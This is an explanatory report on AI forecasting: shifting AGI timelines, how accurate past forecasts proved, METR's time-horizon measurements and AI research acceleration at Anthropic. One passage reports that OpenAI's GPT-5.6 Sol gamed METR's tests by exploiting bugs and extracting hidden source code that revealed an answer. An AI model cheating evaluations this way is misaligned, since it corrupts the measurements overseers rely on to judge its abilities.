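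How far a median should move depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on the time that has passed. If someone gave a milestone a chance F of arriving by now, and it hasn't, their new median is the date by which they had originally given it a chance of (1 + F)/2. If F was 10%, that is the date by which they had given it a 55% chance. When F is close to zero, the median hardly moves. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Someone who had put nearly all their probability on those years could have kept the same median for 25 years.

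The median AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the three rounds since 2016, from 2061 to 2042. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. On a straight-line estimate, the 14 months without HLMI before the next survey should have pushed the median about a year later, to 2048, but it moved five years earlier. Either respondents learned something that made HLMI look closer, or the people who replied in 2024 had different views from the start.

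A run of revisions in one direction is incoherent only if the forecasters could have predicted it. Three revisions are too few to show that they could. If each was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, and it would take six independent revisions to bring that below 5% (calculated). These three weren't independent, since the last two came after the release of ChatGPT and may largely reflect the same change of mind. The first revision moved the forecast by only about a year, over six years.

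Changes in who responded make it even harder to say who, if anyone, should have revised their forecasts sooner. A proper test would follow the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* could do this for 49 researchers across two surveys three years apart, but that is a small sample.

LEAP also follows individuals, and it has repeated a question with a fixed date. In its first wave, experts gave an average chance of 32% that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040. In Wave 8, their averages for the top two levels of the scale were 24% and 11%, or 35% together. Ordinary news could easily cause a rise of three points in nine months, and the two averages don't cover exactly the same people.

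The Metaculus dates show both kinds of movement. The median for the first general AI system went from September 2032 in March 2026 to October 2032 in July, about what one might expect from four uneventful months. By 26 October it had moved 23 months earlier, to November 2030. If forecasters had been able to predict that shift in July, they could have improved their expected scores by entering earlier dates then. The median for weakly general AI also moved 11 months earlier between July and October, but that adds little evidence, because many of the same people probably forecast both questions, and they were reacting to the same news.

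In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, then in April and August 2026 it moved them earlier. This reversal is weak evidence against a steady, predictable drift.

But these revisions aren't a clean test either, because fixing a bug or changing an assumption, as the group did in December and August, can move a forecast date even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

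Pooling the revisions from AI Impacts, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project to get a bigger sample would also be a mistake. If ten forecasters move their dates after the same impressive model comes out, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A convincing test would need many unrelated questions, each with repeated probabilities for the same event by the same date. AI Impacts could contribute data without running another survey, because its averaged curves already give a probability of HLMI for every year in every round.

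## How accurate have earlier forecasts of AI progress been?

Some earlier forecasts of AI progress were too slow and others too fast. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the month it did so. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, yet the United States had more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014. The dates in most AGI forecasts haven't arrived yet, so the record consists mainly of forecasts on narrower questions, most of which looked one to three years ahead.

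### A tournament in 2022

The 2.3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

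By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
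|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four errors aren't independent, because all four results came from better language models. Anyone who underestimated how much language models would improve was likely to get every question wrong.

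Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This is partly because the experts expected faster technological change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

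Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the level of the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

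### Fourteen per cent, then thirty-three

Experts were still underestimating some AI test scores three years later. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

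The problem set changes over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Models may score lower on later sets, but the Forecasting Research Institute says that the question must now resolve at 33% or more. The forecast for 2026 had therefore proved too low by around the start of that year.

A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so AI systems as a group improved less than the single best score suggests.

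Luck may have contributed too. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be almost a 40% chance that at least one scored that high (both probabilities are calculated). Forecasters who predict a record score on a small test should allow for this.

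### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives a fuller record for a single year. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report forecasts they collected from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, expected unusually fast AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people.

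The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
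| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only because it combined two groups of forecasts whose errors happened to offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

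Outdated starting values contributed to two of the biggest misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error. The revenue figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the three companies' true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Applying the forecast growth rate to that total gives about $21.8 billion, which would have reduced the shortfall by 40% (both figures are calculated). Most of the revenue error would have remained, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year.

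Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result (calculated by pooling them), which is close to perfect calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. The revenue result is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone's range for a given question was tested against the same outcome. The roughly 47 people (calculated) whose ranges missed the revenue figure may all have been wrong for the same reason.

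The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score, calculated here from those medians, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time. But in May 2025, after OpenAI changed its rating system, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the calculated score improves to 0.14, so with this few questions, how accurate the forecasts look can depend on whether a single one is counted.

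AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the exercise for 2026. The new edition closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### One forecaster's 2026 so far

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. But she reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated most benchmark scores and had expected revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, some of which she has already scored.

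A January 2026 forecast expected the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. That may well be right, but METR's estimate alone couldn't confirm it because the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

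Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In her August review, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counts two clear successes, both on the easier list. AI systems completed Pokémon games, and several got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She thinks that AI could probably also make a simple visual novel, and that it has met her harder mathematics milestone "in spirit". Planning a wedding for 100 guests remained well out of reach.

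She concludes that AI is reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, but this depends heavily on the doubtful cases. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, or three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate (calculated). Counting both doubtful cases gives four, a third more than expected, but excluding them gives only two.

### Tasks that AI researchers expected by 2028

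AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 offers a longer test. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of independently fine-tuning an open-source language model (training it further for some purpose) by 2028. AI has almost certainly met this milestone. One of the seven RE-Bench tasks is to fine-tune GPT-2, an open model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system had a higher average score than the reference solution across five of the tasks. Some doubt remains because a higher average doesn't prove that the system succeeded at fine-tuning GPT-2.

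The researchers surveyed also gave at least a 50% chance that AI could code a whole payment-processing website by 2028. They were asked only whether a leading laboratory could do this within a year if it chose to, and one probably could. The best evidence is indirect. Planned Obsolescence notes that by February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and a payment site has to be secure, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for a demonstration.

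Respondents were much further off about mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals by about 2045. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026, and formal proof-checking software had verified them. If at least one of these results is worthy of a top journal, the milestone arrived about 19 years earlier than forecast. The milestone concerns the theorem, not the accompanying paper, which some readers doubted AI could write well enough.

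These examples don't give a fair estimate of how often the researchers underestimated the pace of progress, because the definition of "feasible" makes it hard to show that a task was not yet feasible. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task that no laboratory has tried might be feasible too.

An older comparison suggests the opposite. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues shared with the 2016 survey, researchers in the later rounds gave later dates for 15. Either the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about those tasks, or the later respondents were different people with more cautious views.

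### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario includes figures for each stage of its story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same authors, compares how fast each quantity actually changed with the pace in the scenario, and finds that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in the trajectory the forecast's model should have produced, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published trajectory, which contained an error.

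The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. Giving equal weight to each prediction, instead of each category, raises it from about 65% to 75%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities.

In August the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo used about 75%. Progress may have moved slightly closer to the scenario's pace. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was about on trend. But the August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the slow result on SWE-bench. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from grading different predictions.

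The August update was less favorable about the story's events. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of how prominent an issue AI would become for the public.

The scenario wasn't the median forecast of all the authors, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were too bullish. In the scenario, a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat stronger than their later "automated coder" milestone, arrives in March 2027, but Eli Lifland's median was 2030. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, steady progress at about 40% of its pace would reach the superhuman coder in 2030, so 65% was faster than his median implied.

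It's also unclear what the scenario's accuracy for 2025 implies about its later years. Its most disputed claim is that AI will greatly speed up its own development in 2027. Someone who expects progress to continue at the same rate could have agreed with most of what it predicted for 2025. The AI Futures Project itself expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to tell whether the speed-up is coming.

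### Predictions that came too early

Famous people's predictions have a worse reputation than surveys, and some have been wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions. By September it had settled five and marked four of those as missed. The misses were Hinton's prediction, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The fifth, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, was correct.

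Hinton predicted that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", according to a university magazine quoted by the AI Forecast Ledger. The site marks this wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. This growth is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but weaker evidence against his forecast, which was about how well AI would read scans rather than how many radiologists hospitals would employ.

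Altman's prediction is hard to grade for a different reason. Most companies didn't replace staff with agents in 2025, but by September Anthropic was earning revenue from Claude Code at a rate of over $500 million a year. A generous judge might say agents had joined the workforce as programmers. Musk's prediction is much easier to grade.

The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its rate of one hit in five doesn't show how reliable prominent people are in general. Authors who grade their own forecasts may instead be tempted to make their record look better. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), from an annual review of the field, lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, and the report sensibly advises readers to be suspicious of partial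 hits.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

The record only partly supports the common view that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects. Forecast errors seem to depend as much on who made the forecast as on its subject. The 2022 tournament and LEAP, which drew on a broad range of experts, underestimated benchmark scores. The enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey were about right on average, and *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench. Applying the same correction to every benchmark forecast would therefore make some of them less accurate.

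Errors in forecasts of AI's practical effects don't share a common direction either. The AI Digest respondents, Cotra and *AI 2027* all underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Predictions of when AI would take over particular jobs were too early. These errors are compatible, because companies can pay a lot for a tool that helps their workers without laying any of them off, and voters may hardly notice.

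The revenue result is the least expected, but it's close to a single observation because all three forecasts concerned largely the same companies in the same year. Another year in which revenue beat the forecasts would add more evidence than ten more forecasters who were wrong about 2025.

### Fast outcomes resolve first

A question about when something will happen can resolve early only if the event comes early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. About 20 will arrive by the end of 2026, all of them well before her median date. Someone who looked only at those 20 would conclude that she always underestimates the speed of progress. A fair test would check whether about 20 of all 100 milestones had arrived by then.

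The Olympiad question has this problem. If AI had still fallen short of gold in 2025, the question could have stayed open, and the superforecasters' low probability would have attracted no attention. This doesn't excuse them entirely, because a calibrated forecaster would need about 43 independent questions at 2.3% to expect one such surprise (calculated), and the tournament probably didn't have that many comparable questions about AI.

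Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the bias, because they resolve on that date however fast or slow progress is. The AI Digest benchmark questions are of this kind, so their mixed results are more trustworthy than a list of milestones AI has reached.

The bias works the other way for bold predictions with close deadlines, because their misses are counted before anyone can grade more cautious forecasts. Musk's prediction could be marked wrong as soon as 2025 ended, but Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away, which the AI Forecast Ledger also tracks, can't be graded for years unless human-level AI arrives sooner.

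### From one year to ten

So far, forecasters' accuracy about 2025 hasn't shown whose dates for AGI to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

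One reason is that people with very different long-term views can make the same short-term forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are a weaker sign of how close AI is to doing real work. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of them is right about that.

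An error in a seemingly minor assumption about growth can also ruin a ten-year forecast, because the error compounds. Cotra's long-range model estimated when developers would have enough computing power for transformative AI. In a passage that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander says that the model was close on spending and the price of computing, but that it had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. At those rates, AI training would be 2.3 times more efficient than forecast after one year and over 4,000 times more efficient after ten (both calculated).

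More questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will have done well, and their Brier scores on this question will differ by less than 0.01. We can learn much from it about which group to trust only if he does.

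## Do current forecasts fit the measured trends in AI capability?

LEAP's experts expect AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks in 2030, later than the September 2026 to February 2027 range implied by the doubling times fitted to METR's data. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo's April forecast of an automated coder by mid-2028 requires the horizon to double slightly faster than any of those fits. But the trend is measured on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and AI does much worse at the messier work inside AI companies.

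### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the times of those who finish a task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

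ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here a reflects how capable the agent is, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it crosses 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve gives it about a 91% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 36% on 32-hour tasks (calculated).

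The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. A colleague who knew the code might need much less time.

### Running out of hard tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

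METR needs both tasks that a model usually fails and tasks it usually completes to locate the 50% point. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also less reliable, because as of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

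Cheating makes the best models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden source code that revealed an answer. Its 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR doesn't consider either figure reliable.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The enlarged task suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish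 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Five doubling times

Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.37 doublings. The last column of the table is counted forward from 8 May 2026.

| Doubling time | Data | Eight hours at 80% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models released since 2024, as of January 2026 | Early September 2026 |
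| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | Early October 2026 |
| 129 days (about 4 months) | Models released since 2023, as of April 2026 | End of October 2026 |
| 188 days (about 6 months) | All models, as of April 2026 | Late January 2027 |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | Late February 2027 |

The 89-day figure comes from METR's January update, and the seven-month figure from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The writer Dror Poleg reports the 129-day and 188-day figures, which are METR's own fits. All four figures are for 50% horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

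The rates differ mainly because they are fitted to different periods. A fit that goes back to 2019 gives a lot of weight to models that nobody uses any more, while a fit from 2024 uses fewer models, and the newest have the noisiest measurements. METR also calculated the 89-day figure before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. Lee thought in April that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The November update makes that less likely, because the rate is still close to the faster estimates now that METR has harder tasks.

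For the eight-hour test, the choice hardly matters, because the earliest and latest dates in the table are less than six months apart. Counting from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would make all the dates about a month earlier.

### What LEAP's dates would require

For LEAP's forecasts to come true, the rate would have to change by much more than these rates differ from one another. The table shows how slowly the horizon would have to double after 8 May 2026 for each group's median forecasts to come true. It places each eight-hour date in the middle of its year.

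| Group | Eight hours | Doubling time required | End of 2026 | Doubling time required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 36 months | 3.4 hours | 58 months |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 19 months | 3.5 hours | 44 months |
| Public | 2037 | 98 months | 3 hours | Already exceeded |

For the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 to be right, the horizon would have to grow at less than half the slowest measured rate, a doubling every seven months. The experts' forecast of 2030 would require about a fifth of that rate, and the public's forecast of 2037 about a fourteenth. If growth had instead continued at one of the measured rates, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be between about 7 hours (doubling every seven months) and 20 hours (doubling every 89 days). All three groups expected half of that or less.

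The panelists had less information than this comparison assumes, because METR published the Mythos result only three days before the survey closed. Their year-end forecasts roughly continued the seven-month trend from the old record of 1.5 hours. That was reasonable, but it was the slowest of the trends, and by 8 May one new model had nearly reached the level they forecast. The old starting point doesn't justify the 2030 date, though, since the same trend would still reach eight hours in 2027.

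AI may already be close to an 80% time horizon of eight hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of one working week means 40 hours, and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon is a little under eight hours (calculated). An estimate from a different index, described below, is roughly nine hours. Both are rough conversions and don't replace a measurement by METR. Still, the end-of-2026 forecasts look clearly too low, and the experts' forecast of 2030 looks very hard to defend.

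### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so it can track models that are too good for METR's older tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index among the models METR has measured. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. At that rate, the horizon would double every 4.3 months (calculated), in line with METR's recent figures.

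The superforecasters' date requires the horizon to double only every 19 months, in which case the index should rise by about three points a year. No such slowdown had appeared by September. However, this isn't fully independent support for METR's trend, because the five-point rule comes from METR's measurements. The index and METR's measurements also both rely on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

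### Sixty thousand verdicts from workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do at work. People with experience of the work, rather than an automatic marker, rated the results from 1 to 9, where a 7 means that a manager would accept the output without edits. They gave over 60,000 ratings in total.

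Across all models, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. For the best models, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, by 2030 the models would meet the minimum standard on 88–97% of the tasks and the better-than-average standard on 78–91%. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, because progress in computing power, hardware and algorithms could slow.

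Their data also show why a time horizon can mislead outside software. Success falls steeply as tasks get longer in METR's tests, but in the workers' ratings, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at under three seconds (both calculated, the second from far outside the range of most of the data). The same models could therefore look very capable or barely capable, depending on which horizon is quoted. Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time of task length at 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's, but each doubling corresponds to only about two percentage points of success (calculated).

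The choice of tasks also favours the models. The researchers tested only text-based tasks, and kept only those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. A 90% success rate on these tasks does not cover physical work or much of what makes a job hard, such as deciding which task to do next.

Even so, the projection poses a problem for both the earliest and the latest forecasts. On the fastest assumptions Mertens and colleagues consider, AI in 2030 still does worse than an average worker on some of the selected tasks, and so falls well short of AGI as LEAP defines it. But someone who expects AGI in 2050 has to explain why closing the remaining gap should take another twenty years. The data end in 2025, so they can't show whether the stronger models of 2026 changed the pace.

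### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In September he read OpenAI's figures for its real research tasks as flat, but newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) don't fit that reading. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. The last two come from fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two estimates.

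| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, AI is improving on OpenAI's real work nearly as fast as on METR's tests, though from a much lower level. At 80% success, it has barely improved. The 19-month figure could be far off, because it rests on a crude curve through two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of task lengths used to estimate them. But Naam reaches a similar conclusion. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

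Naam thinks the benchmark exaggerates the horizon by a factor of 33, which is the ratio of the roughly nine hours mentioned earlier to his own figure of 16 minutes. METR itself warns that its contractors may need much longer than experienced staff, but Naam points out that this was supposed to explain a factor of ten at most.

Vague requests, rather than limits in AI's ability, may explain part of the slow movement at 80% success. If a tenth of researchers' requests are too vague for anyone to fulfil, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A company can fix some of that by writing better instructions. But for unattended work, reliability matters more than an occasional success on a long task, so Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that METR's horizon measures how much work one can hand over.

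Results also vary a lot by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but on 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Some of METR's November tests depended on judgement. In these, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

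Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget below which AI is better value than human researchers. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, and the best two models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR hadn't yet tested the models released since the summer, and further gains on this task are unusually hard to find because many volunteers have already spent two years making the training much faster.

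### Firms' use of AI

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). A time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that companies won't let AI work unsupervised just because it sets new records.

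The Census figures are relevant to forecasts of jobs and growth, not to forecasts of AI capability. Even for jobs and growth, they can miss large increases in AI use because they record only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that goes from one chatbot subscription to thousands of agents is in the 18% both before and after.

### Has research at Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough for the company to make two years' progress in one. In August, the company said it didn't think its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). METR then spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing staff.

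METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

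METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast (calculated), just short of Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but is giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether it has.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company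 whose cooperation it depends on.

The numbers have other possible explanations too. METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. The case for a lasting change depends heavily on three models that Anthropic hasn't released.

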